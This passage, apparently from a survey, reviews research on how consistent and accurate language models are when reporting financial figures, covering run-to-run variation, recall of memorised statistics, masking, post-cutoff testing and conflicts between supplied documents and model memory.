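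A temperature of zero also does not make an answer correct. If a model gives the wrong growth rate a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4, random sampling produces the right answer in 40% of runs, while a temperature of zero produces the wrong answer every time.

### Consistent and wrong

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) sorts answers by whether they are correct and whether they stay the same when a tester presents the question differently, for example by shuffling the answer options. This gives four combinations, which also apply to exact repeats. For the company whose revenue rose from 400 to 480, a set of runs counts as right if its first answer is right, since that is normally the only answer a user sees.

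| Combination | Growth reported in five runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | Divided the increase by last year's revenue each time |
| Consistent and wrong | 16.7%, 16.7%, 16.7%, 16.7%, 16.7% | Divided it by this year's revenue each time |
| Varying and right | 20%, 16.7%, 20%, 20%, 16.7% | Switched between the two |
| Varying and wrong | 16.7%, 20%, 80%, 20%, 8% | Switched, and sometimes misplaced the 80 or the decimal point |

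Someone without the accounts can't distinguish the first two rows, even with more runs, because runs that all make the same error agree perfectly. But growth has one correct value, so if two runs give different figures, at least one is wrong. If the most common answer makes up a share m of the runs, at least 1 − m of the answers must be wrong. All of them could be wrong, including the most common one.

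In the Federal Reserve task, the most common label for each sentence accounted for 95.3% of GPT-3.5-turbo's answers and 92.3% of GPT-4o-mini's. If each sentence has one correct label, at least 4.7% and 7.7% of their labels, respectively, were wrong. GPT-4o-mini labelled 21% of the sentences "dovish" (favouring lower interest rates) and GPT-3.5-turbo only 11%, so on at least a tenth of the sentences, one of the two models usually gave the wrong label, even if it did so consistently.

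Wang and Wang found that the models were more consistent than human experts at judging the tone of news sentences. Even where the experts were divided, the models' runs agreed about 97% to 98% of the time. The comparison is not like for like, because it is between several people and repeated runs of one model. But it shows that a model can repeatedly give the same answer to a question that has no obvious answer.

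### Combining several runs

A simple remedy for variation is to run the model several times and take the most common answer. Wang and Wang tried this on the Federal Reserve sentences that had received different labels. Combining three to five runs raised the share of results matching the most common label by eight or nine percentage points, to about 94% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 91% for GPT-4o-mini. Averaging the lengths of five summaries cut the typical difference from 8.5% to about 3%. Combining 20 runs brought smaller further gains, which are partly artificial because two groups of 20 drawn from the same 50 runs share about eight runs.

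Taking a majority vote across runs makes answers more consistent, but it can make them less accurate. If there are two possible answers and each run is independently right with probability q, a majority of three runs is right with probability 3q² − 2q³. Voting therefore raises accuracy from 80% to 90% when q is 0.8, but lowers it from 30% to 22% when q is 0.3.

Wang and Wang saw both effects when they compared the models' labels for news sentences with experts' labels. They used sentences on which the runs disagreed but most experts agreed. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, voting raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.75 to 0.84 and lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's from 0.29 to below 0.23. They suggest that older models may have inflexible decision boundaries, but the arithmetic of voting alone could explain the result.

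### Different models, same text

Using several models instead of one can expose errors that a single model repeats. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different developers score 1,946 earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment, clarity and political risk. The average correlation between the models' rankings of the calls was 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.85 for sentiment and 0.32 for integrity.

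The measure with the most explicit rule had the lowest correlation, 0.23. The models had to count specific items, such as names, dates and amounts of money, and divide the count by the number of words. The median count ranged from 12 items for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. The models' word totals ranged from about a tenth to more than twice the true number. Substituting the true totals raised the correlation to 0.47.

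Other disagreements were about meaning. When Best Buy's managers discussed import tariffs in November 2024, OpenAI's model put the company's political risk at 0.75 out of 1, and Alibaba's Qwen put it at 0. Both models' explanations mentioned the tariffs.

Boustanifar and Mansouri split the variation in scores into three parts: differences between calls that the models agree on (C), a tendency of some models to score everything higher or lower (M), and the remainder (R). Each part was about a third of the total on average. For an average of seven models, they calculate

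reliability of the ranking = C / (C + R/7),

reliability of the score itself = C / (C + M/7 + R/7).

For the measure of uncertainty, C, M and R were 21%, 62% and 17%, which gives a reliability of 0.90 for the ranking but only 0.65 for the score. Averaging therefore gives a good idea of which calls express the most uncertainty, but the score still depends heavily on the choice of models. Both formulas count anything the models share as signal, so an error common to all seven would raise the apparent reliability.

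Newer models agree with each other more. When Boustanifar and Mansouri switched to versions current in September 2026, the correlation between OpenAI's and Google's models on 250 of the calls rose from 0.37 to 0.61 for the counting task, but only from 0.68 to 0.73 for clarity.

### Asking again for the same statistic

For the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025), two data scientists asked chatbots for the quarterly percentage change in British GDP in 1973. They took the Office for National Statistics (ONS) figures as correct.

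| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Microsoft Copilot, first run | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Microsoft Copilot, second run | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT, first run | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT, a later day | declined | declined | declined | declined |
| Llama 3.1 without web access, four runs | −1.5 to 0.5 | −0.4 to 0.8 | −1.9 to 1.9 | −0.9 to 3.6 |

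ChatGPT's first answer accurately reported an outdated ONS page that was still online. The Market Research Society suspects that Copilot's first answer also came from an outdated page. It cannot have been the same page, because Copilot's figures differ from that page's in all four quarters, but it might have been another old version.

This was a small, informal test, and the inputs were not identical even though the questions were repeated. A chatbot that searches the web may find different pages each time. Llama had no web access, but its four runs were in one conversation, so its later runs included the earlier answers as context. The test shows what users experience when they ask again, but not how much of the variation comes from the model itself.

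### When consistency matters for its own sake

Some users need the same output each time, even if consistency does not make it more accurate. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) gives the example of a bank that uses a model to assess credit and must show regulators that identical customers get identical decisions. Auditors may also need to reproduce a decision months or years later. Keeping a copy of every output, as the Market Research Society advises, would let an auditor see what the model produced, but it would not ensure that the next identical customer got the same decision.

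Khatchadourian and Franco ran five models 16 times on each task at temperature zero, counting outputs as consistent only if the text was identical. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-3-8B, were consistent every time, including when writing summaries for clients. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B was consistent in 12.5% of runs. The researchers conclude that small models suit regulated work better. Five models are too few to show that size is the cause, and both work at IBM, which makes Granite. The test measured consistency, not accuracy, so a small model could pass by repeating the same mistake.

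Variation between runs lets researchers run a model many times and publish the most convenient result, which Wang and Wang call "G-hacking". They consider the risk low. In their simulations, which used summary length to predict an invented outcome, 97% of conclusions about statistical significance were correct despite random differences between runs. But they treated one set of the model's own outputs as the truth, so the simulations could not detect an error shared by every run. Kim, however, reports in an abstract on language models in financial research that measures from a single run can produce unstable estimates and spurious significance. Boustanifar and Mansouri recommend that researchers name the exact model version and check their results with a second model.

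Inconsistency also makes input-change tests harder to interpret. Suppose a model reports growth of 20% in nine runs out of ten and 25% in the tenth, whatever the document contains. A tester changes revenue from 480 to 500, which should raise the reported growth from 20% to 25%, and runs each version once. The tester has a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) of seeing that change. Running both versions several times would show that the model gives the same mixture of answers to each.

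## Financial figures recalled with no document supplied

Researchers can test how far recall could explain a correct summary by asking a model for a figure and giving it only the name and date.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o to recall economic statistics and stock market levels from between January 1990 and February 2025. The model's training data end in October 2023, so this range let them compare its answers for dates before and after the cutoff.

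| Figure requested | Average error before the cutoff | Average error after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| Ten-year government bond yield | 0.06 points | 0.48 points |
| S&P 500 share index, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Nasdaq Composite share index, daily close | 1.80% | 20.48% |

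For dates after the cutoff, GPT-4o's answers for the S&P 500 were 16.8% too low on average, as expected if it was giving old levels for an index that had since risen. It declined to answer for 62 of the 354 trading days.

An error of 0.26 points for unemployment is still small, but the rate changes slowly, so an old value is a good guess. Small errors also mean little when the question contains recent figures. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues supplied the previous two days' levels of the S&P 500, the average error was 0.50% before the cutoff and 0.64% after. Repeating the previous day's level would probably do about as well. The direction of the change is more informative. GPT-4o got it right on 81% of days before the cutoff and 54% after.

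GPT-4o recalled the share prices of large companies better than those of small ones. For month-end prices before the cutoff, the average error was 11% for the largest fifth of companies and 25% for the smallest fifth. Among the best-known companies, the error was 0.4% for Meta but 36% for Apple, whose recalled prices were usually too low. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that older prices are less prominent in the training data. Share splits could also explain the difference, because many sources restate pre-split prices at a lower level, and Apple split its shares several times in the period while Meta never did.

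Newer models can recall figures from company accounts. In *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents*, Ye (2026) asked two of them for 126 annual revenue figures from 19 companies. DeepSeek V4 Flash came within 5% of the true figure in 84% of attempts, and Qwen3.8-27B in 49%. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked models for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large American companies. They counted an answer as correct if it was within five cents or 10% of the true figure, whichever was larger, and compared each model's answers for quarters before and after the point where its financial knowledge ended.

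| Model | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21% | 14% |

Li and colleagues put the same questions to an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, to check whether the later quarters were simply harder to guess. Sol's score fell 47 points more than Qwen's, and Luna's fell 16 points more. The other two models' falls did not differ significantly from Qwen's. Sol's remaining 31% probably consists mostly of guesses that fell within the tolerance, though Sol may have learned some later results in training.

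### Telling recall from a good guess

A model that has learned how markets usually behave could produce plausible figures without having memorised them. *NumLeak* (Kotawala, 2026) tested for this by comparing several series of numbers. The main series, from a widely used academic data library, was the monthly return on American shares minus the return on short-term government debt.

| Model | Correlation with true returns | Answers within 0.25 points |
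|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.99 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.94 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.57 | 12% |

No model came within 0.25 points more than 15% of the time on the five less famous series in the same library, though general fluency with numbers should help equally with those. Kotawala also asked the models for series that do not exist. Three Claude models declined all 180 times, but five models from other developers gave a number in 295 of 300 cases, so a confident answer is not by itself evidence of recall.

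For 14 months near the end of the training data, Opus answered for about eight and Sonnet for about three. Their answers were still very accurate, although Sonnet's three months are too few for a correlation to be very informative.

Recall can also depend on how someone asks. Sonnet could give individual monthly returns accurately, but when asked which of two months had the higher return, it was right only 52.5% of the time. In a separate experiment, Kotawala trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on an invented monthly series. When each value appeared 20 times in the training text, the model reproduced all 30 tested values exactly. When each appeared five times, its written answers bore almost no relation to the true values. But it gave the true value a higher probability than the alternatives in 67% of cases, compared with 20% by chance, which suggests that a model can store a figure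 and still fail to give it when asked.

Models can recall some statistics much less accurately than others, which a reader would not expect. *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on American statistics going back to the 1940s. For the 2010s, the model's typical error was 0.07 points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation. It was larger for GDP growth (1.07) and growth in industrial production (2.6), which both swing more from quarter to quarter.

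Statisticians publish a first estimate of GDP and revise it later. When Crane and colleagues asked Claude for the revised figure, its answers best matched a weighted average of 59% revised figure and 41% first estimate. When they asked for the first estimate, the best match was 66% first estimate and 34% revised figure. The model was apparently blending the two, which can produce a number that nobody published. Companies sometimes restate old results, so recall of their accounts could go wrong in the same way.

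### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Researchers who test forecasting on past events often tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010, asked it for GDP growth in each quarter, and checked whether its answer was on the correct side of 2.5%. In the version they emphasise, they put the instruction only in the system prompt, the background instructions a developer gives a model. GPT-4o was right for 97.6% of quarters up to the end of 2010 and 98.0% of later ones. Without the instruction, it was right for 40% of quarters after its real training cutoff.

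The 40% figure is based on very little data. The paper counts six quarters, although 40% implies two correct answers out of five. Even so, a model that was right 98% of the time would get two or fewer right in less than one in 10,000 five-question tests.

The result also depends heavily on where the instruction appears:

| Where the instruction appeared | Later quarters answered | Later quarters refused | Answers on the right side of 2.5% |
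|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 50 | 1 | 98.0% |
| User's message only | 18 | 32 | 66.7% |
| Both | 13 | 38 | 69.2% |

GPT-4o usually refused when the user's message contained the instruction, so the instruction had an effect. But Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that even a large fall in accuracy could not show that the model had stopped using memorised information.

Their argument compares two sets of parameters. Call the real model's parameters θ, and let θₜ be those that the same training would have produced from text available at date t. The researcher wants the forecast that θₜ would give, Yₜ*, but can observe only what θ gives when told to ignore later events. The reasoning then goes as follows:

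1. The instruction changes the model's input but not its parameters, so θ still contains whatever it learned about the outcome.
2. If the forecast is right, the model may have inferred the outcome from earlier information, or it may have recalled it.
3. If the forecast is wrong, the model may have reasoned badly from earlier information, or it may have used its knowledge of the period to imitate a forecaster who could not know the outcome.
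4. Every possible forecast therefore fits both explanations, and none of them reveals Yₜ*.

Economists call such a quantity non-identified, meaning that no amount of this kind of data could determine it. Retraining a model to forget later events doesn't solve the problem, because the model may only have learned to leave them out of its answers.

The argument is sound, but it is about what a model's answers can prove when only the instruction changes. It does not show that recall and skill are equally likely explanations, and other comparisons can provide more evidence. A tester can alter the accounts being summarised so that they contradict what the model remembers, or check whether forecasts are better where recall is stronger.

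Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, tested how well Llama-3.3-70B recalled share price movements. They gave it a company and a date and asked whether the share price had gone up or down, allowing the answer "unknown". They measured recall as the combined probability of "up" and "down". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the price soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

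Gao and colleagues then had the model predict the next day's share price from news headlines. On average, a one-step improvement in its prediction was associated with a return 0.21 points higher. This effect was 0.067 points larger, or about a third, where recall was one standard deviation stronger. In 2024, after the model's December 2023 cutoff, recall fell almost to zero and the extra effect disappeared. News about heavily covered companies might be easier to interpret for reasons other than recall, but the extra effect should then have continued into 2024. This is good evidence that memory had improved the earlier predictions, although it relies on a single year of later data.

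In *Fake Date Tests* (2026), Bank of Russia economists Eliseev and Seleznev tested whether changing the date changes a model's forecasts. They gave models the US interest rate, GDP growth and inflation at some point in the past and asked for a forecast one year ahead. One version of the question gave the real date, such as May 2005, and told the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002. The other gave the same figures and instruction but set the date to February 2030. A model that follows the instruction should produce the same range of forecasts for both versions.

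Each version was run 100 times for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed for all three statistics. With figures from November 2008, the models gave lower forecasts under the real date, usually because they treated the figures as the start of a recession. With figures from May 2021, they forecast higher GDP growth under the real date because they assumed a recovery from the pandemic.

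The models' explanations often did not show this. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave sensible reasons, based on the 2008 figures, why a recession was likely, and mentioned no later event. Given the same figures with the date 2030, it rated inflation the greater risk.

A model might respond to dates for reasons unrelated to memory. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by allowing the model to use knowledge up to August 2025 and comparing its forecasts for different future dates. The forecasts varied, but in most cases much less than they did between the real and fake dates. They warn that a model could pass their test while using forbidden knowledge in both versions.

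### Facts and judgements in a summary

Lopez-Lira and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks where knowing the future would change the answer. They consider the extraction of names, dates and reported numbers typically unaffected. For example, the correct revenue figure from a company's 2007 accounts is the same whatever happened in 2008. Their conclusion does apply to judgements of tone and importance, including which risks in those accounts matter. An analyst who knows about the 2008 financial crisis would probably pick out exposure to housing loans, and a model trained on later text may do the same.

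In the earlier example, hindsight can change a judgement such as "a strong year", but not the facts that revenue was 480 and growth was 20%. It can also change the choice of what to include, which affects a summary even if every number in it is right.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues acknowledge that memorised facts could contaminate the extraction of facts from a document. With ordinary accounts, the user would see the right figure whether the model recalled it or read it. The problem appears when memory and document differ, for example because the company has restated its results.

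Kotawala found evidence that a model's recall can affect its judgements. Told only the month, Sonnet 4.6 rated how positive the mood was in the American stock market. Its ratings correlated at 0.74 with the market's actual returns, but at 0.02 after Kotawala removed the part that Sonnet's own recalled returns could explain. The ratings were apparently based on remembered returns. Sonnet had no document to judge, though, so recall could have a much smaller effect on a summary of supplied accounts.

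Hindsight can help a reader who wants to know which warnings in a 2007 report proved important, but it misleads one who wants to know how the report looked at the time. When a company has only just published its results, the model has no later events to recall.

### Removing names, dates and figures

Another way to prevent recall is masking, which removes the details that identify a document. A University of Chicago study of earnings forecasts used anonymous financial statements for this reason. Masking can work only if the model cannot identify the company from what remains.

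Lopez-Lira and colleagues took the opening statements of earnings calls and replaced names, numbers, places and times with labels such as "location x". One masked statement still mentioned design centres, a retail division and a change in the tax laws. GPT-4o correctly identified the company as Ethan Allen, a furniture company, and the period as the first quarter of 2018.

| Company or group | Company identified | Quarter and year identified |
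|---|---|---|
| Apple | 100% | 93.2% |
| Meta | 100% | 2.0% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 1.4% |
| Large companies | 65.8% | 8.1% |
| Medium companies | 40.8% | 7.3% |
| Small companies | 30.9% | 5.8% |

Apple is an exception. For most calls, GPT-4o could not identify the quarter, and it would need to know the quarter to recall the right results.

Masking worked better on short texts. From a single masked headline, GPT-4o identified 7.5% of the companies in the largest tenth. Lopez-Lira and colleagues compare this with 1.4% for random guessing, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%.

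GPT-4o can sometimes identify the company in a masked text it did not see in training, apparently from general knowledge of what companies do. Given a month of masked headlines about one company, it named the company in 21% of cases from before its training cutoff and 29% of cases from after it, though there were only 133 later cases. Newer models can also identify companies from three passages of masked filings. In Ye's study, Qwen3.8-27B identified 66% of companies this way and DeepSeek V4 Flash identified 79%.

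Hiding only the dates also has a limited effect. According to *MemTrial* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini's way of dividing money among types of investment did better than an equal split for periods before its knowledge cutoff and worse for periods after it, even with the dates hidden.

A model that can identify a company may still not use the results it remembers. Ye had models research pairs of companies and predict which would grow faster, using only documents from before a set date. He expected models that saw the real names to do more research on the company whose future revenue they recalled better. Neither model did, and DeepSeek did less. DeepSeek also chose correctly in 29 of 48 comparisons both with and without the names. Li and colleagues likewise supplied models with documents for forecasting earnings. After the newer models' knowledge ran out, their errors did not grow significantly more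 than the older model's. This was true even of Sol, whose recall had fallen sharply.

Masking can also remove information that the task needs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a company laying off 10,000 employees. At a struggling retailer this suggests deepening trouble, while at a profitable technology company it may suggest careful control of costs. After masking, both announcements could read "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees".

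To measure the loss, they asked GPT-4o-mini to estimate from earnings calls how likely a company was to have its credit rating cut within a year. They used calls from after the model's cutoff, so it could not have remembered the outcomes. Its estimates from the original text still predicted downgrades better than those from masked text. When they used both estimates together, the masked one added nothing statistically significant. GPT-4o and o3-mini gave broadly similar results.

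Leaving either names or numbers in the masked text recovered more of the original estimate than leaving in places or other details. Wu and colleagues attribute about 41% of the loss to the model choosing different evidence and 59% to the model interpreting the same passage differently.

A fall in accuracy after masking does not measure how much a model relied on recall, because masking may also have removed information the model was using from the text. Unchanged accuracy is also ambiguous, because the model may still have recognised the company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, noting that a headline about a smartphone maker's weak Chinese demand in late 2018 is specific enough to be useful but also specific enough to identify Apple.

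### Documents dated after the cutoff

Using documents from after the knowledge cutoff avoids the trade-off, because the model can't recall the new results and every name and number can stay in place. Web search has to be off, or the model could look the results up.

A model's knowledge does not end exactly at its stated cutoff. In the Federal Reserve study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors for most statistics roughly doubled over the year before its cutoff, perhaps because people had not yet written much about those months. Knowledge can also extend past the stated date. Li and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, then estimated the month when each model's accuracy finished falling to its lower level.

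| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Accuracy reached its lower level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |

These estimates can be wrong by several months. For Sol, repeating the analysis with different samples of questions usually gave a month between March and June. A tester would be safer using documents from well after the stated cutoff.

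A new annual report also contains old information. If revenue rose from 400 to 480, only the 480 is new, and the model may have memorised the 400 from last year's accounts. The most useful questions are therefore about figures that the company had not published before.

The main practical difficulty is the shortage of data from after a model's training cutoff. Each new model usually has a later cutoff, so testers have to keep collecting new documents. Lopez-Lira and colleagues criticise studies that base their conclusions on data from before the cutoff and check them against only a few later cases, because a small sample can easily miss a large effect of memory. They recommend making the later data the main test. Some researchers instead train models only on text from before a chosen date, but these models are much smaller than the leading ones.

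## Reference text altered to contradict what the model remembers

Masking and recent documents prevent a model from relying on memory in a test. A tester can instead supply a document that contradicts what the model remembers and see which version it reports. Researchers call this contradiction a context–memory conflict. Most experiments on it use general knowledge, such as who directed a film, and only a few use company accounts.

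### The first substitution experiments

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions with short factual answers, each paired with a passage containing the answer, and automatically replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with a different answer of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When they asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, their model still answered Germany.

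They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. If p_o is the share of altered passages for which it gave the original answer, and p_s the share for which it gave the substitute, the memorisation ratio is

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

The ratio M leaves out answers that match neither the original nor the substitute. If a model gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30%, M is 20/70, or 29%, although only half of the model's answers follow the passage.

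Longpre and colleagues mainly tested versions of T5 that they had trained to answer questions from passages. A version trained on general questions rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and it gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. A version trained on news questions gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. On questions that resembled the training data, M rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest.

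These results depended heavily on training. For one model, the ratio M was 27% to 30% when the answer had appeared in its training questions and 1.5% when it had not. Adding altered passages to the training data cut M on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found a ratio below 3.6% for general questions in a model trained on several passages per question. Different training could therefore remove part of the 2021 models' tendency to give the remembered answer instead of the one in the passage.

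### Copying and answering

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) tested whether the effect of a conflict depends on how the model has to use the text. To establish each model's own answer to a question, they first asked it in several ways whether each of two conflicting answers was right. They kept the question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other.

Each question then had a passage that agreed with the model, a plausible one that contradicted it and an implausible one that GPT-4o had written. For example, one question asked for the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. The agreeing passage described fishing, while the plausible contradiction listed fields such as IT, medicine and engineering. Sun and colleagues used the passages in five tasks:

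- copy the sentence that answers the question;
- answer from the passage alone;
- answer from the model's own knowledge and ignore the passage;
- combine the passage with that knowledge;
- answer from two passages that disagree.

They tested five small open models and GPT-5.2. The table shows the open models' results for the first two tasks. The copying score measures overlap with an acceptable sentence, and the answering score is the percentage of correct answers.

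| Model | Copying, passage agrees | Copying, plausible contradiction | Copying, implausible | Answering, passage agrees | Answering, plausible contradiction | Answering, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.7 | 77.3 | 85.2 | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 54.4 | 66.2 | 74.3 | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 |
| OLMo2-13B | 67.4 | 67.3 | 73.4 | 25.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
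| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |

Contradictions barely affected copying, but they lowered every model's score for answering. GPT-5.2 also lost about 31 points on answering when the passage was implausible. Sun and colleagues call this the largest such fall, but their appendix shows larger ones for both Qwen models.

They explain the difference by how much knowledge each task needs. Copying a sentence requires no knowledge of its subject, whereas answering in other words draws on what the model has learned. This explanation is reasonable, but the tasks also differed in another way. The answering task was multiple choice and included the remembered answer among the options, but the copying task did not show the model that answer.

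A fall in the answering score also does not prove that memory overrode what the model read. Suppose a model reads 60% of passages correctly and recalls the answers to the rest. It will score 100% when the passages agree with its memory. When they contradict it, the score will fall to 60% because recall no longer gives the right answers for the passages the model did not read correctly, even if recall never overrides a correct reading.

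Sun and colleagues then added a rationale, a few sentences explaining why the new answer was right, to the plausible contradictions. For Qwen2.5-14B, this raised accuracy from 70.2% to 85.5% when the task was to answer from the passage, and lowered it from 25.7% to 4.1% when the task was to ignore the passage. Repeating the original passage until it was about as long as the version with a rationale also made the models use it more, but reduced accuracy less when they were supposed to ignore it. Part of the rationale's extra influence may therefore come from repetition.

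### How certainty and instructions change the result

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five larger models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The simplest version put one false sentence before the question, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter". In another version, the model first answered without any document. Its answer stayed in the conversation, and the next message introduced the false sentence as coming from a new source that disagreed. In a smaller experiment with 100 questions, the model was told which source to use.

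The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. Jeripity Venkata used Wikipedia page views to sort facts into obscure, medium and well known.

| Model | False sentence alone, well-known facts | After its own answer, obscure facts | After its own answer, well-known facts | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 100% | 7.6% |
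| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 100% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 100% | 50.6% |

The instruction had the largest effect for most models. Claude and GPT-5.5 could ignore the false sentence almost completely, but did so only when told to. Certainty made a clear difference once the model's own answer was in the conversation, when most models stuck to well-known facts more than obscure ones. Jeripity Venkata attributes the fall from the first column to the earlier answer. However, only that version included the message "New source disagrees", which may have caused some of the resistance.

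Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct memory for the altered text to contradict. This matters less for GPT-5.5 because, in a version of the test that merely reminded it of its earlier answer within a single message, it adopted the false answer 98% of the time whether or not its earlier answer had been correct.

Models seem to follow the document much more in these results than in those of Sun and colleagues, even though both studies told them to rely on it. Part of the difference is probably that a single sentence directly stating the answer is easier to use than a passage that needs interpreting. Jeripity Venkata also suggests that Longpre and colleagues found more resistance to altered text because swapping names leaves a passage incoherent. That is plausible, but the study did not vary coherence, and chatbots of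 2026 differ from T5 in many other ways.

### Measurements on Qwen3.5

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) changed whole documents instead of single facts. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, wrote 12 questions for each, and made ten versions with invented names, dates and numbers in place of the real ones. They tested nine models, including two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

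| Model | Correct, original text | Correct, invented details | Wrong answers that matched the original fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.1% | 86.3% | 2.3% |

The last column covers reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiarity helps models reason, but that models rarely skip the reasoning and recall the answer. The first conclusion is well supported. The second is narrower than it appears, because the invented versions also replaced the names, and text about a fictional company is unlikely to prompt a model to recall Toyota's figures.

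Changing only some of the details is closer to altering real accounts. When Tighidet and colleagues did this, accuracy fell until about half the details were invented, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest.

They also compared two versions of the small model OLMo-3 to check whether reasoning before answering helps. The version that reasons step by step scored 15.0 points higher on the original texts and 12.6 points higher on the invented ones, so the gap between its scores on the two kinds of text was 2.4 points wider.

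De Bosschere, Lyonnais and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification du conflit entre mémoire paramétrique et mémoire contextuelle*, tested Qwen3.5 on programming problems that require NumPy, a popular library of mathematical functions. They supplied documentation for an imaginary new version that either added "_v2" to each function's name or capitalised the first letter, so that "mean" became "Mean". A model that wrote the familiar name was relying on memory. They ran the code against both the new and the old names, and gave the model up to ten attempts.

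The largest model, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 81% of the problems when the names were unchanged. When the documentation explained the capital-letter rule, it solved 68% with the new names and none with the old. When the documentation only listed the new names, it solved 36% with the new names and 23% with the old. The remaining 41% failed with both, so a conflict can cause a model to fail without making it revert to what it remembers. The "_v2" change lowered the score much less, with 73% solved when the documentation explained the rule and 70% when it did not.

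Some runs were incomplete, so these percentages cover between 53 and 150 of the 159 problems and are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that the test is easier when the tester explains what has changed than when the tester replaces a figure without saying so.

### How the two sources compete inside a model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier parts of the text, while other components add associations stored during training. Their contributions go into the same running total, which the model finally turns into a probability for every possible next token. An altered set of accounts raises the probability of "500", while memory raises that of "480". If each figure is a single token, the balance between them is

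Δ = log P(500) − log P(480).

At Δ = 2, the document's figure is about 7.4 times as likely as the remembered one (e² ≈ 7.4), and at Δ = −2 the remembered figure is more likely by the same factor. Anything that strengthens the contribution of either the document or the model's memory can change the result. The calculation doesn't require the model to detect that the two disagree.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, measured this balance for world capitals in 31 open models, using false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London". They estimated which answer each model favoured after every layer. The two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers, which shows where the preference becomes visible but not what causes it.

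Earlier researchers had labelled some attention heads "memory heads" and others "context heads". Fouilhé and colleagues point to later work in which the same head switched roles when the conflict between memory and context changed slightly. Nobody has yet found a simple, reliable switch between the two.

The wording of the prompt also affects whether a model gives the answer it remembers or the one in the document. In Qwen3-14B, the share of remembered answers differed by 95 percentage points between a plain question and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". Replacing the bare false statement with a coherent passage made all 31 models more likely to give the document's answer, by a median of 19 points. Unrelated text had inconsistent effects. Placing a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised one model's use of the statement from 29% to 93%,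 but lowered it by up to 39 points in another family of models.

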